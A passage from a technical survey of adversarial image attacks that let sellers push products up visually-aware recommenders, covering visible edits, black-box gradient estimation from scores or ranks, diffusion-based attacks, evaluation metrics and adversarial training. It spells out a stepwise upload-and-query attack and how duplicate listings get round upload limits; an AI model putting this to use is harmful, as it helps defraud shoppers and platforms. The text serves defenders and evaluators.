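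SEMA does not face the trade-off between strength and image quality, because the seller can use as sharp a picture as they like. It can be used against any type of recommender that uses product images. It is also hard to call it an abuse, since honest sellers show shoes with jeans too, and a shopper who buys the shoes gets the shoes in the picture.

### Visible edits found by trial and error

A seller who can observe scores can test which visible edits work. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this for new videos on short-video platforms in *Beyond Covers and Titles*. Their attack, REAP, chooses among edits that any creator can make: a caption or sticker on the cover image, new colours, a crop, and three extra hashtags in the title. It tries 120 random combinations, keeps the best, and uses another 80 trials to adjust details such as the caption's size and position. In each trial, REAP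 averages the video's rank over 500 test users and four simulated rounds of the platform's compression and resizing. Wang and colleagues concede that real creators can rarely query scores this way.

On a recommender built on SigLIP, a public network that processes images and text, REAP moved a new video past about 32% of the catalogue for users with unrelated interests. The share of those users with the video in their top 500 rose from 1.5% to 15.2%. The hashtags contributed a good part of these gains, so this is not purely an image attack. When Wang and colleagues chose the edit on a substitute model, without querying the real one, the attack still gained 24 percentage points.

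They also repeated the search with random words in place of captions and hashtags that suited the audience. Random words achieved 25.7 of the 32 points, so most of the gain came from finding any edit that the model happened to overrate, rather than from the edit's meaning. This casts some doubt on the explanation for SEMA. Liu and Larson did not test an inset of an unpopular item, so it is unclear how much of c-SEMA's effect came from the jeans rather than from having a second object in the frame.

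In the same experiments, a white-box pixel attack put videos into the top 500 for 91.5% of the target users when the model read the altered pixels directly, but for only 0.6% after the simulated platform re-encoded the upload. Video platforms process uploads more heavily than most shops process photographs, and a pixel attack designed to survive re-encoding might do better. Still, EXPA and the attack described next were tested without such processing, so their published results may be too high for a platform that converts every upload.

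### Estimating the missing half of the gradient

Cohen and colleagues showed how a seller can recover information about a user's taste from the recommender's own output. Let g be the vector that shows how fast the score rises with each image feature, which is Eᵀγ_u under the simplified VBPR. The gradient from the previous section is then

∇ₓs = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ g

An attacker who has downloaded the extractor can compute the factor ∂f/∂x but has to estimate g, which has 2,048 entries for ResNet50.

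This split makes the attack affordable. Black-box attacks on image classifiers usually estimate the gradient over the pixels themselves, and Cohen and colleagues say that even efficient ones need tens of thousands of queries. Here the attacker has to estimate 2,048 numbers instead of about 150,000, and a rough estimate turns out to be enough. For one target user, the attack runs as follows:

1. Open a shopper account with the same purchase history as the target user.
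2. Make 32 variants of the current picture by adding a little random noise to each.
3. Run the variants through the public extractor and record how each one changes the features, Δf_k.
4. Upload the variants one after another and record how each one changes the item's score for the shopper account, Δs_k.
5. Find the shortest vector g that satisfies Δf_k·g = Δs_k for all 32 variants.
6. Backpropagate g through the extractor and move every pixel value by one grey level in the direction that raises the score.
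7. Start again from the new picture, up to 20 times.

Step 5 involves 32 equations with 2,048 unknowns. Such a system is *underdetermined*, which means that infinitely many vectors satisfy it. If the rows of a matrix ΔF are the feature changes Δf_k, the shortest solution is

g = ΔFᵀ(ΔF ΔFᵀ)⁻¹Δs

This solution sets the effect to zero in any direction that the variants did not test. In the four-item example, the true g is (2, 1, 1). Suppose two uploads change the features by (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0). The score rises by 0.2 and 0.1, so the first two entries of the estimate are 2 and 1. Neither upload changed the third feature, so the shortest solution sets its entry to 0. The estimate (2, 1, 0) is wrong but still useful, because changing the features by a tenth of it, (0.2, 0.1, 0), raises the score by 0.50, compared with 0.55 for a change of the same length along the true g.

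32 variants suffice for 2,048 features, probably because they test the directions that matter most to the attack. Noise in the pixels moves some combinations of features much more than others, and an attacker can also push a picture furthest along those combinations. If the variants' feature changes pointed in completely random directions instead, the estimate would capture on average only 1/64 of the squared length of g.

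### Working from ranks

Few shops display scores, but all of them display an order. Cohen and colleagues therefore also convert ranks into approximate scores. If the item with variant k has rank r_k in a catalogue of N items, they set

s_k = 1 − r_k/N

This assumes a linear relation between rank and score. A straight line would fit poorly over the whole catalogue, but it fits well enough here because the variants differ so little that their scores lie close together. The line's slope and height do not matter, because a constant added to every score disappears from the differences Δs_k, and a constant factor disappears when the attack takes the sign of the gradient. Cohen and colleagues found that the linear version worked better than one that assumed normally distributed scores and was given their true spread.

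A shop may also hide most of the ranking. In the experiments on partial ranks, the attacker could see only the top 1% of the list, or about 4,550 items in the Clothing dataset. A random new item usually ranks lower, so the attacker cannot see its rank and cannot start the attack. To solve this, Cohen and colleagues add a shopper account that has the target's purchase history plus one extra item, chosen to bring the pushed item into view. They estimate the gradient for this account and subtract the extra item's presumed share, which requires two more helper accounts.

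The table gives HR@20 over 100 random user-item pairs, with 20 steps and 32 variants per step. It also includes the white-box results from the previous section for comparison.

| Dataset and recommender | White-box | Scores | Ranks | Top 1% of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Clothing, DeepStyle | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Electronics, VBPR | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
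| Electronics, DeepStyle | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Ranks are about as useful to the attacker as scores, so a shop gains almost nothing by hiding scores alone. Hiding most of the ranking weakened the attack a lot on Clothing, but on Electronics with VBPR the attacker did much better with partial ranks than with full ones. With 100 pairs, the gap between 0.50 and 0.27 is too large to be due to chance, and Cohen and colleagues do not explain it. Until someone does, an operator should not rely on a short visible list as a defence. However, most shops show far fewer than 4,550 items, and nobody has tested the attack on a list of a few hundred.

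Cohen and colleagues also tried two simple alternatives that need no estimation: replacing the item's picture with that of the most popular item in its category, or blending 1% to 10% of that picture into the item's own. Both moved items up by thousands of places on average, yet almost none reached a top 20. This fits the limit on hook attacks, since a bestseller's look can occasionally be enough to reach the top five in a list of 1,002 candidates but hardly ever is in a catalogue of 455,412 items.

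### What the uploads cost

An attack with 20 steps and 32 image variants per step requires 640 uploads for one item and one target user. The attacker can use fewer uploads by accepting more visible noise. With ranks on the Clothing dataset, 64 variants per step reached an HR@20 of about 0.5 in eight steps, or 512 uploads. With 16 variants per step, the same result took 15 steps but only 240 uploads. The extra steps change the picture more, because each one can shift every pixel value by another grey level.

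More variants do not always help. The attack failed with 2,048 per step, which is enough to determine g uniquely. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the particular variants. For VBPR, the cause may simply be errors in the scores, which the experiment could only approximate from ranks. Solving a large system of nearly parallel equations can greatly magnify small errors. With exact scores, 2,048 variants would give the exact gradient, because VBPR's score is linear in the features.

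In *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) object that a seller seldom knows a target user's full history and so cannot copy her account. This is a fair criticism of the attack on a single user, but Cohen and colleagues also tested an attack on the general population, which needs no real histories. The attacker opens 200 accounts, each with one random purchase. Cohen and colleagues first attacked these accounts in turn, which failed because raising the pushed item's score for one account lowered it for many others. They then ordered the accounts by that score before each step and attacked the one a quarter of the way down the list. This focuses the attack on shoppers who are already fairly close to being shown the item.

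With only the top 1% of ranks visible, the pushed item reached the top 20 for around 1.6% of users. On the Clothing dataset, which has 127,055 users, that would be about 2,000 people. These experiments used 64 variants per step, so a full run of 20 steps takes 1,280 uploads. A seller who has automated the uploads could find 2,000 placements for a single new product worth the effort.

### What upload limits would change

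Cohen and colleagues did not test limits on uploads, but such limits would slow the attack. If a shop accepts ten picture changes a day for a listing, 640 uploads take 64 days and 240 take 24. If it extracts features only once a night, the attacker can test one picture per listing per night, and 240 uploads take eight months. Liu and Larson suggest freezing a picture once the item starts collecting interactions, which could end the attack before it reaches that many uploads.

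A determined seller can get around a limit on each listing by creating duplicates. The score of a cold item depends almost entirely on its picture, so 32 duplicate listings with slightly different pictures would be as useful to the seller as 32 successive uploads to one listing. The shop should therefore count changes per seller, and link sellers who share bank details or addresses. Ordinary duplicate detection could also find hundreds of nearly identical pictures from one source, without any knowledge of adversarial images.

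The seller can also make better use of the answers. Cohen and colleagues estimate g afresh at every step because their method makes no assumption about the recommender. Under VBPR, however, g is the same for every picture, so a seller who guessed this could combine all the answers into one estimate and reuse it for other products until the next training run. An upload limit would therefore slow the first attack much more than the later ones.

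Limits on new accounts would help too. Under VBPR, a new account returns useful results only after the platform has trained on its purchases or computed a user vector for it in some other way. If those purchases have to be real, 200 accounts also cost money.

### IPDGI and SC-DAG

Since 2024, several attacks have used *diffusion models*, image generators that start from a noisy picture and remove the noise in steps until the result resembles the photographs they were trained on. An attacker can introduce a change during these steps, and the model produces a natural-looking picture that includes it.

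Like EXPA, Chen and colleagues' attack, IPDGI, aims to bring an item's features closer to those of a popular item. They assume the attacker knows only the extractor. In practice, the attacker also needs a collection of catalogue pictures and some idea of how popular each item is, which a seller could gather from the shop's website.

IPDGI differs from EXPA in how it chooses the popular item, which Chen and colleagues call the reference. EXPA uses the same hook for every target, so it may have to make a shoe look like a pair of jeans to the extractor. IPDGI first groups the catalogue pictures into clusters with similar features, then takes the most popular item in the target's own cluster. Because the two pictures already have similar features, a smaller change can bring those features close together.

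The attack then computes a perturbation p towards the reference, by default with a magnitude of 16, and mixes it into the random noise n that the diffusion model starts from:

xₜ = √a·x + √(1 − a)·(p + n)

The number a, between 0 and 1, falls as the process adds more noise. The model then removes the noise step by step, while an extra term keeps the result close to the original picture. Chen and colleagues used a public model trained on ImageNet and ran only 15 steps, because longer runs made the pictures drift from the originals. They expect the model to remove the visible distortion but leave enough of p to affect the ranking.

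To measure image quality, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of pictures and is 0 if the sets are identical. They compared IPDGI with Liu and Larson's hook attack, which they call AIP:

| Dataset | Target items | FID, AIP | FID, IPDGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | 112 | 114.55 | 14.25 |
| Amazon Baby | 6 | 265.48 | 22.54 |

The pictures in the IPDGI paper support the general conclusion that IPDGI leaves less visible damage, but the exact figures are less reliable. FID is a statistical measure that normally needs thousands of pictures, and Amazon Baby had six target items. AIP also had a budget of 32, twice IPDGI's default. The gain in exposure was mostly a few per cent.

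Chen and colleagues also tested the attack without clustering, so that every item had the same popular reference. Exposure was lower than with clustering for all three recommenders, and in some cases lower than for pictures that had passed through the diffusion model with no perturbation. A badly chosen reference can thus be worse than none, which agrees with Liu and Larson's experience with the grey coat. Larger perturbations did not reliably increase exposure.

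Lin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SC-DAG*, also pull an item towards a reference, but choose one that balances popularity with similarity in content. They criticise earlier attacks for spreading changes over the whole picture. SC-DAG instead finds the outlines of the objects and concentrates the changes on the meaningful regions. It makes them in a *latent space*, a compressed version of the picture from which a decoder can rebuild the full image. They report that SC-DAG promoted items more than earlier methods against several recommenders, with changes that people could hardly notice and little effect on other recommendations. They call the attack "visual shilling", although it uses uploaded pictures rather than fake shoppers.

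### Adversarial styles and AUV-Fusion

*Attacking Visually-Aware Recommender Systems with Transferable and Imperceptible Adversarial Styles* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called SPAF. According to *AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025), SPAF transfers the visual style of popular items to the target item's image without changing the object shown. The attacker trains the style model on one shop's data and can use it against another. Training is slow compared with similar attacks, at about 18 hours per dataset on a high-end consumer graphics card, but a seller would need to do it only once.

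Ling and colleagues' own attack, AUV-Fusion, assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the recommender or its extractor but has the purchase histories of 10% of users, about 3,400 people on Amazon Men, and the pictures of the items they bought. The Amazon datasets consist of public reviews, so a seller could collect similar data from the site. The assumption is much harder to meet on a platform that ranks by private clicks.

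The attack first learns a vector for each observed user from which items she bought and how they look. A small neural network turns this vector into a perturbation of 3,136 numbers, the same size as the picture's latent version. The attack adds the perturbation to the noisy latent version, removes the noise in 50 steps, and decodes the result into a full picture. The network is trained to make the new picture keep the content and structure of the original while having features that match the user's vector. To compute these features, Ling and colleagues use a public network such as ResNet as a stand-in for the platform's own.

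They attacked the ten items with the fewest interactions in each dataset. All attacks in the comparison had the same restricted data, which puts INSA at a great disadvantage. The HR@20 results were:

| Attack | VBPR, Amazon Men | VBPR, Tradesy | DVBPR, Amazon Men | DVBPR, Tradesy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPA | 0.0020 | 0.0099 | 0.0022 | 0.0061 |
| INSA | 0.0066 | 0.0122 | 0.0026 | 0.0066 |
| SPAF | 0.0119 | 0.0137 | 0.0056 | 0.0073 |
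| AUV-Fusion | 0.0451 | 0.0137 | 0.0063 | 0.0076 |

AUV-Fusion clearly beats the other attacks only on Amazon Men with VBPR. It is unclear how much it raised the hit ratio there, because Ling and colleagues don't report one for the unaltered pictures. They used Liu and Larson's code and a similar two-stage ranking. If their lists also held about 1,000 items, an item placed at random would have an HR@20 of 0.02. Every other result in the table is below that.

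It is also doubtful that knowledge of users' preferences explains the success. When Ling and colleagues switched off the perturbation, so that the attack did little more than pass the picture through the generator, HR@20 for VBPR on Amazon Men was still 0.0228, about half of the 0.0451 reached with the perturbation. When they trained the attack on Tradesy's shoppers and used it on Amazon, HR@20 was 0.0433, nearly as high as with Amazon's own shoppers. It looks as if the generator gives pictures some general quality that makes this particular model rank them higher, much as random captions did in the experiments on video covers. If so, a seller would not need the purchase histories, and the attack would be easier to mount than its description suggests.

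To test whether people notice the changes, Ling and colleagues showed 100 volunteers 50 pairs of pictures for five seconds each and asked them to pick the original. The volunteers' accuracy was closer to chance with AUV-Fusion than with the other attacks. A shopper never sees the original next to the altered version, so even changes that volunteers spotted in this test could go unnoticed in a shop.

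### Changes that are no longer pixel noise

Defences that clean or detect altered pictures usually learn from examples, most of which contain the fine noise of FGSM and PGD. Chen and colleagues point out that one such filter, AiD, needs pairs of clean and attacked pictures to train on, or enough knowledge of the attack to make them. A filter's success against another attack probably depends on how closely that attack's changes resemble the noise the filter learned from.

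| Attack | What the seller needs | What happens to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| SEMA | A popular item | New visible content |
| REAP | Observed ranks for test users | Captions, stickers, new colours, crops |
| EXPA | Extractor, popular item | Noise of up to 32 grey levels |
| Cohen and colleagues' attack | Extractor, shopper accounts, hundreds of uploads | Noise of up to 20 grey levels |
| IPDGI | Extractor, popular items in each cluster | A new version of the whole picture, close to the original |
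| SC-DAG | A popular and similar item | Changes concentrated on the object |
| SPAF | Pictures of popular items | A new style, with the same object |
| AUV-Fusion | Some purchase histories | A new version of the whole picture |

Only EXPA and the attack of Cohen and colleagues produce the familiar kind of noise. IPDGI is a borderline case. It starts from a perturbation of limited size, but the diffusion model then redraws the picture with no limit on how far a pixel can move from its original value. The same goes for AUV-Fusion, where changing one number in the latent version can alter a whole patch of the image. SPAF changes properties such as colour and texture, which also vary among genuine photographs, so a filter could remove the change only by altering genuine photographs too.

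SEMA and REAP add no noise for a filter to remove. Liu and Larson did not test image compression against SEMA because, they argue, any compression strong enough to defeat it would also make unaltered images useless to the recommender. Whether filtering would stop the diffusion attacks is an open question. Chen and colleagues discuss compression and reconstruction as possible defences against IPDGI but test neither, and Ling and colleagues test AUV-Fusion against an adversarially trained recommender but not against a filter.

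## Measuring how far an attack moves an item

The results above use several measures, including hit ratios, exposure rates and average changes in score. Figures with the same name can mean different things, because research teams rank the attacked item against different sets of items and attack different kinds of item. An operator comparing published attack results with those from its own system, or a defended system with an undefended one, needs to know what each figure measures.

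### Counting places in the list

Let r(u,i) be the rank of item i for user u, and let [r(u,i) ≤ k] equal 1 if the item is in the user's top k and 0 otherwise. Cohen and colleagues define the hit ratio over a set S of attacked user-item pairs:

HR@k = (1/|S|) Σ [r(u,i) ≤ k]

In Liu and Larson's experiments, S contains every pairing of a user with one of the 1,000 attacked items. An increase of 0.01 on Amazon Men therefore means that an average attacked item appears in the lists of about 340 more users. When researchers measure accuracy instead, S pairs each user with the item they chose, so a high value indicates accurate recommendations.

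The hit ratio weights first place and k-th place equally and gives no credit to an item that just misses the list. The average can also hide differences between pictures. An HR@5 of 0.25 could mean that every altered picture puts its item in the top five for a quarter of users, or that a quarter of the pictures do so for all users and the rest for none.

The *exposure rate* usually has this definition, where T is the set of attacked items and U_i is the set of users who have not yet interacted with item i:

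ER@k = (1/|T|) Σ_i (number of users in U_i with i in their top k) / |U_i|

For a cold item, U_i contains all users, so the exposure rate equals the hit ratio. Chen and colleagues use ER@k to evaluate their diffusion attack IPDGI but give no formula. They report that unpopular items on Amazon Beauty had an ER@20 of 0.067 under VBPR before any attack. This looks odd under the usual definition, because the average item in a catalogue of 1,480 can only reach 20/1,480, or 0.014. Either the recommender favoured items that few people had bought, or Chen and colleagues count exposure differently.

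*NDCG*, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more weight to higher places. It adds up rel(p)/log₂(1 + p) over the places p from 1 to k, where rel(p) is the relevance of the item in place p, and divides the sum by the highest value any ordering could reach. If each user has a single relevant item, at rank r, this reduces to

NDCG@k = 1/log₂(1 + r) if r ≤ k, and 0 otherwise

Chen and colleagues use normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) to measure an attack's side effects on ordinary recommendations. NDCG gives a relevant item more credit the higher it ranks, with 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.39 for fifth. With altered pictures for 112 items on Amazon Beauty, VBPR's NDCG@5 fell from 0.0306 to 0.0297. With six altered items on Amazon Baby, it was the same to four decimal places. An attack can succeed even if NDCG is stable, because one item can gain thousands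 of placements while hardly affecting average accuracy.

For attacks on a whole category, such as sandals, Anelli and colleagues define the *category hit ratio* as the share of a user's list that the category occupies:

CHR@k = (1/k) Σ_p [the item in place p belongs to the attacked category]

They then average over users. By this formula CHR cannot exceed 1, but their tables contain values as high as 5.3. The values also grow almost in proportion to list length, from 0.64 at k = 20 to 1.49 at k = 50 for sandals under VBPR. A share of the list would stay about the same, so the tables evidently give the number of items from the category in each list. An evaluator must also assign items to categories before the attack, because a successful attack makes the classifier put sandals in another category.

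Anelli and colleagues add *nCDCG*, a version of NDCG for categories, because CHR does not show which sandals gained or where they ranked in the list. Under PGD with a budget of 8, the number of sandals in VBPR's top-20 lists grew by a factor of 2.5 and nCDCG@20 by a factor of 2.7, which suggests that sandals also moved up within the lists.

### A large change in score can leave an item out of sight

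*Prediction shift* is the average change in the score of the attacked items over all users:

Shift = (1/(|T|·|U|)) Σ_i Σ_u (s*(u,i) − s(u,i))

Here U is the set of all users, and s and s* are the scores before and after the attack. Liu and Larson's results on Amazon Men show that this average can be a poor guide to rank. INSA is their attack with full access, EXPA imitates the features of a bestseller, and c-SEMA pastes a picture of the bestseller into the image.

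| Recommender | Attack | Prediction shift | HR@5 after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexRank | INSA | 16.13 | 0.830 |
| AlexRank | EXPA | 15.94 | 0.004 |
| VBPR | INSA | 3.27 | 0.268 |
| VBPR | EXPA | 3.16 | 0.015 |
| DVBPR | EXPA | 4.80 | 0.065 |
| DVBPR | c-SEMA | 4.82 | 0.018 |

Under AlexRank, the two attacks raised scores by almost the same amount, but INSA's hit ratio was about 230 times as high. Attacks with similar average shifts can have very different hit ratios because a user counts as a hit only if the item overtakes its rivals for that user. Suppose an item trails fifth place by 4 points for each of ten users. An attack that adds 3 points for every user has an average shift of 3 but produces no hits. An attack that adds 5 points for two users and takes 1 point from the other eight has an average shift of only 0.2, but an HR@5 of 0.2. This is how INSA could lower the average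 score on Tradesy and still raise the hit ratio.

Shifts are also not comparable between recommenders. Doubling every user vector in the simplified VBPR would double every shift without changing any ranking.

The average gain in rank can mislead too. When Cohen and colleagues gave items a bestseller's picture, the items rose by thousands of places on average but almost never reached a top 20. In their Clothing catalogue of 455,412 items, an item that starts in the middle and gains 5,000 places moves from about 227,700th to about 222,700th. A move from 21st to 1st counts as a gain of only 20 places, although it is worth far more to the seller.

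An item's starting rank also affects the measured success of an attack. When Cohen and colleagues grouped the results of their rank-based attack by initial rank, items that began nearer the top got into the top 20 sooner and more often. A test on items that are already fairly relevant to the target users will therefore make an attack look stronger than a test on random items would.

### Ranking against a sample of rivals

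Many studies save computing time by ranking an item against 100 randomly chosen items instead of the whole catalogue. In a catalogue the size of Amazon Men, with 110,636 items, an item ranked 1,000th has 999 items above it. Each randomly chosen item has a 0.9% chance of being one of them, so a sample of 100 contains 0.9 of them on average. The item therefore ranks first in about 40% of samples and in the top five in 99.8%, although a shopper shown the top five items from the full catalogue would not see it.

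Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, give a general formula. An item with rank R among N items gets into the top k against n random rivals with probability

P = Σ C(R−1, m)·C(N−R, n−m) / C(N−1, n), for m from 0 to k−1

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and m is the number of sampled rivals that rank above the item. (The paper prints N−1 in the first term, but its own example requires R−1.) For Amazon Men, the formula gives these values of HR@5:

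| True rank | 100 random rivals | 1,000 random rivals | Whole catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |

Sampling can exaggerate or hide an attack's effect. With 100 rivals, an attack that lifts an item from 10,000th to 1,000th place appears to raise HR@5 from 0.05 to 1.00, although nobody sees the item in either position. An attack that lifts it from 1,000th to first place appears to do nothing. Nor does the test show a fall from first to 1,000th place when an attack pushes a liked item down.

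Yin and colleagues tested each liked item against 100 random rivals, so their HR@5 of 0.312 on clean images means that roughly 31% of liked items ranked in the top 5% of the catalogue. A defence that restores this figure has returned that share of liked items to about the top 5%, which on Amazon Men is still more than 5,000 items.

Sampling can change which of two models looks better. In one of Hidasi and Czapp's comparisons, a model that was 8.1% better on the full catalogue was 4.7% worse with 100 random rivals. They tested recommenders that predict the next item in a shopping session, but the formula depends only on ranks and applies to any recommender. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) finds that, among samples of 10, 50 and 100 items, larger ones agree better with full ranking. Choosing popular rivals more often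 does not solve the problem, according to the studies that *Negative Sampling in Recommendation* (2024) surveys. Some researchers have tried to correct sampled results mathematically, but *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) warns that even the best correction may be inaccurate for top-k measures.

Full ranking is usually practical. Hidasi and Czapp produced 887,369 lists over 172,756 items each in 205 seconds on one graphics card. Testing an image attack can take even less computation, because altering one item's picture leaves all other scores unchanged until the next training run. The evaluator can store, for each user, the k-th highest score among the other items. The attacked item is in the top k exactly when its score exceeds this stored score, so each new picture needs only one comparison per user.

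### Does AIP work?

Liu and Larson concluded that their attacks, which they call Adversarial Item Promotion (AIP), are a practical danger to recommenders that use images for cold items. Chen and colleagues reran AIP and found almost no effect. These are their ER@5 results, where AMR is a version of VBPR with adversarial training:

| Dataset | Recommender | No attack | AIP | IPDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
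| Amazon Beauty | VBPR | 0.0095 | 0.0091 | 0.0149 |
| Amazon Beauty | DVBPR | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0171 |
| Amazon Beauty | AMR | 0.0183 | 0.0173 | 0.0187 |
| Amazon Baby | VBPR | 0.0180 | 0.0160 | 0.0187 |
| Amazon Baby | DVBPR | 0.0170 | 0.0168 | 0.0180 |
| Amazon Baby | AMR | 0.0157 | 0.0153 | 0.0165 |

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because Chen and colleagues tested only EXPA, the version of AIP that imitates a popular item. Their results do not apply to INSA, which had much larger effects. EXPA's gains for VBPR were also modest in Liu and Larson's experiments. However, the difference between a ninefold increase on Amazon Men in one study and a slight decrease in the other needs an explanation.

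Chen and colleagues ranked all items, which they note gives lower values than ranking against a small random sample. They cite Liu and Larson among the studies that used such samples, but Liu and Larson's 1,000 candidates were not random, because BPR had picked them to suit the user. Chen and colleagues' full catalogues contain 1,480 and 1,009 items, so the lists are similar in length, and Liu and Larson's competing items are probably harder to outrank. List length therefore does not explain why AIP failed. Liu and Larson's set-up does favour the attack in another way, because it guarantees the new item a place among the candidates. Ranking the same item against all 110,636 products could only lower its position.

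The choice of attacked items probably matters more. Liu and Larson attacked cold items, whereas Chen and colleagues removed items with fewer than ten interactions and attacked those with 10 to 19. Under VBPR, such an item has a learned vector and an offset that do not depend on its picture. Chen and colleagues' catalogues also have over 40 interactions per item, compared with about two on Amazon Men, so purchases probably determine more of the ranking. But DVBPR has no such vector or offset, and AIP also failed against it, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

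The popular item that AIP imitates may explain some of the rest. Liu and Larson had already seen EXPA backfire on Tradesy, where the grey coat it imitated ranked poorly itself. Chen and colleagues say in one place that AIP picks a popular item at random and in another that it always uses the most popular one. They also ran the attack with a learning rate of 0.001, a tenth of the original, though they say they kept the original settings. The lower rate might produce a less effective perturbation, but 5,000 steps were enough to use the whole budget of 32, and the visible damage to the pictures shows that the attack changed them a lot.

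Competition between attacked items also limits what the Amazon Beauty figures can show. Chen and colleagues replaced the pictures of all 112 targets, while Liu and Larson attacked one item at a time. A top-five list has five places, so even if the 112 targets filled every list, their average ER@5 would be about 5/112, or 0.045. An item attacked alone can reach 1.0. On Amazon Baby, with six targets, this limit is too high to matter.

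IPDGI's gains are small and uncertain. Its best result, a rise in ER@5 from 0.0095 to 0.0149 on Amazon Beauty, corresponds to about 47 more users per item. ER@10 rose only from 0.0270 to 0.0273, or about three users per item, so nearly all of the gain came from items that moved from places six to ten into the top five. On Amazon Baby under VBPR, the increase of 0.0007 is about four users for each of six items. The tables give no margins of error, and with so few items, a different selection could easily have reversed the smaller differences.

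Both findings can be true. Imitating a popular item seems to do little for established products in a small, dense catalogue, but it can help a new product that the platform places among the candidates, if the popular item suits many users. EXPA performed poorly on the least popular items in Ling and colleagues' tests, which also suggests that the attack is unreliable. Nobody has yet run AIP and IPDGI on the same cold items with a full ranking. Until someone does, Liu and Larson's results are the more relevant warning for an operator with many new listings.

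### How visible is the change?

An attack that visibly damages the picture may raise an item's rank but put off buyers, so a test should measure how noticeable the change is as well as how far the item moves. The budget ε is easy to enforce, but it limits only the largest change to any pixel value, not how many pixels change or where. Brightening a whole photograph by eight grey levels may go unnoticed, while random noise of the same size can show clearly on a plain background. The budget also has little meaning for a pasted inset or a picture that a diffusion model has redrawn.

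*SSIM*, the structural similarity index, compares small windows at the same position in two pictures. For windows a and b it is

SSIM = (2·μ_a·μ_b + c₁)(2·σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂))

The μ terms are average brightnesses, σ_a² and σ_b² are variances, σ_ab is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The picture's score is the average over all windows. With the usual constants, random noise of plus or minus four levels lowers SSIM to about 0.79 in a perfectly flat area, but only to about 0.996 in a textured area with a variance of 2,000. This fits Cohen and colleagues' observation that noise first became noticeable in white backgrounds.

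The average SSIM score depends on how much background a photograph contains, so a threshold that suits one shop's pictures may not suit another's. The score also drops after harmless changes, such as shifting the whole picture by a few pixels.

For the Fréchet Inception Distance (*FID*), an image network called Inception turns each picture into a vector of features. If m₁ and m₂ are the average vectors of the two sets of pictures, and C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, then

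FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID does not compare each altered picture with its own original, although Chen and colleagues write that an FID of 0 means no difference between two images. If a shop shuffled its photographs so that every product had the wrong one, FID would still be 0. Small samples also make FID unreliable, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 112 pictures. An attack on one network's features may also shift Inception's features, so a high FID may partly reflect the strength of the attack rather than visible damage.

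SSIM and ε are useful for describing an experiment, but both require the original picture. A platform does not have the original when a seller uploads an altered picture, so it cannot use either measure to screen uploads. To find out what shoppers notice, the evaluator has to show pictures to people, preferably one at a time, as in a shop.

### A protocol for a fair test

1. Choose the attacked items at random before running any attack, and report cold and established items separately. A few hundred of each is a reasonable minimum. With 100 independent user-item pairs, a measured hit ratio of 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.1 either way.
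2. Put every picture, altered or not, through the platform's normal upload process before extracting features.
3. Keep the recommender's parameters fixed. If the test includes retraining, retrain several times on the original pictures too, to see how much the results vary without an attack.
4. Rank each item against the whole catalogue. If the platform selects candidates first, also run the real selection stage and report how often the item gets through.
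5. Report HR@k for the number of items shoppers actually see and for at least one longer list. Include the spread across items and the ranks before and after the attack.
6. Repeat the test with random noise of the same size and with a bestseller's picture. For a diffusion attack, also run the generator without the perturbation. An attack that does no better than these controls owes its gains to something other than its method.
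7. Calculate margins of error by resampling items as well as users. All users see the same altered picture, so thousands of users cannot make up for having only six items.
8. Attack one item at a time, then many at once, and measure the effect on the ranking of ordinary items in both cases.
9. Repeat the attack at several budgets, including 4 and 8, and show a sample of the pictures to people who do not know which ones are altered.

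## Adversarial training and image compression as first defences

Before adding a new network to clean or inspect pictures, a platform can train the recommender to tolerate shifted features, replace the feature extractor with one whose features shift less, compress every upload, or stop sellers from changing pictures.

### How AMR trains against shifted features

Tang and colleagues proposed Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), which keeps the simplified VBPR score but adds a perturbation Δ_i to the item's feature vector during training:

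s′(u,i) = γ_u·(γ_i + E(f_i + Δ_i))

The length of Δ_i may not exceed a limit, written here as ρ to distinguish it from the pixel budget ε. Tang and colleagues call it more intuitive to perturb the pixels, but they wanted to avoid training the extractor along with the recommender. AMR works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary VBPR until it stops improving.
2. Draw a triple (u, i, j), in which user u chose item i but not item j.
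3. Find the perturbations Δ_i and Δ_j within the limit that raise the ranking loss most.
4. Hold these perturbations fixed and update the user vector, the item vectors and E.
5. Return to step 2 with a new triple.

If d is the chosen item's lead with the original features and d′ its lead with the perturbed ones, step 4 reduces

−ln σ(d) − λ ln σ(d′)

plus the usual penalty on large parameters. The second term acts as a regulariser, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0, AMR is ordinary VBPR.

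For a single triple, step 3 has an exact solution. Let g = Eᵀγ_u, the direction in feature space that raises the user's score fastest. The worst perturbations move the chosen item's features by ρ against g and the other item's features by ρ along g, so

d′ = d − 2ρ‖g‖

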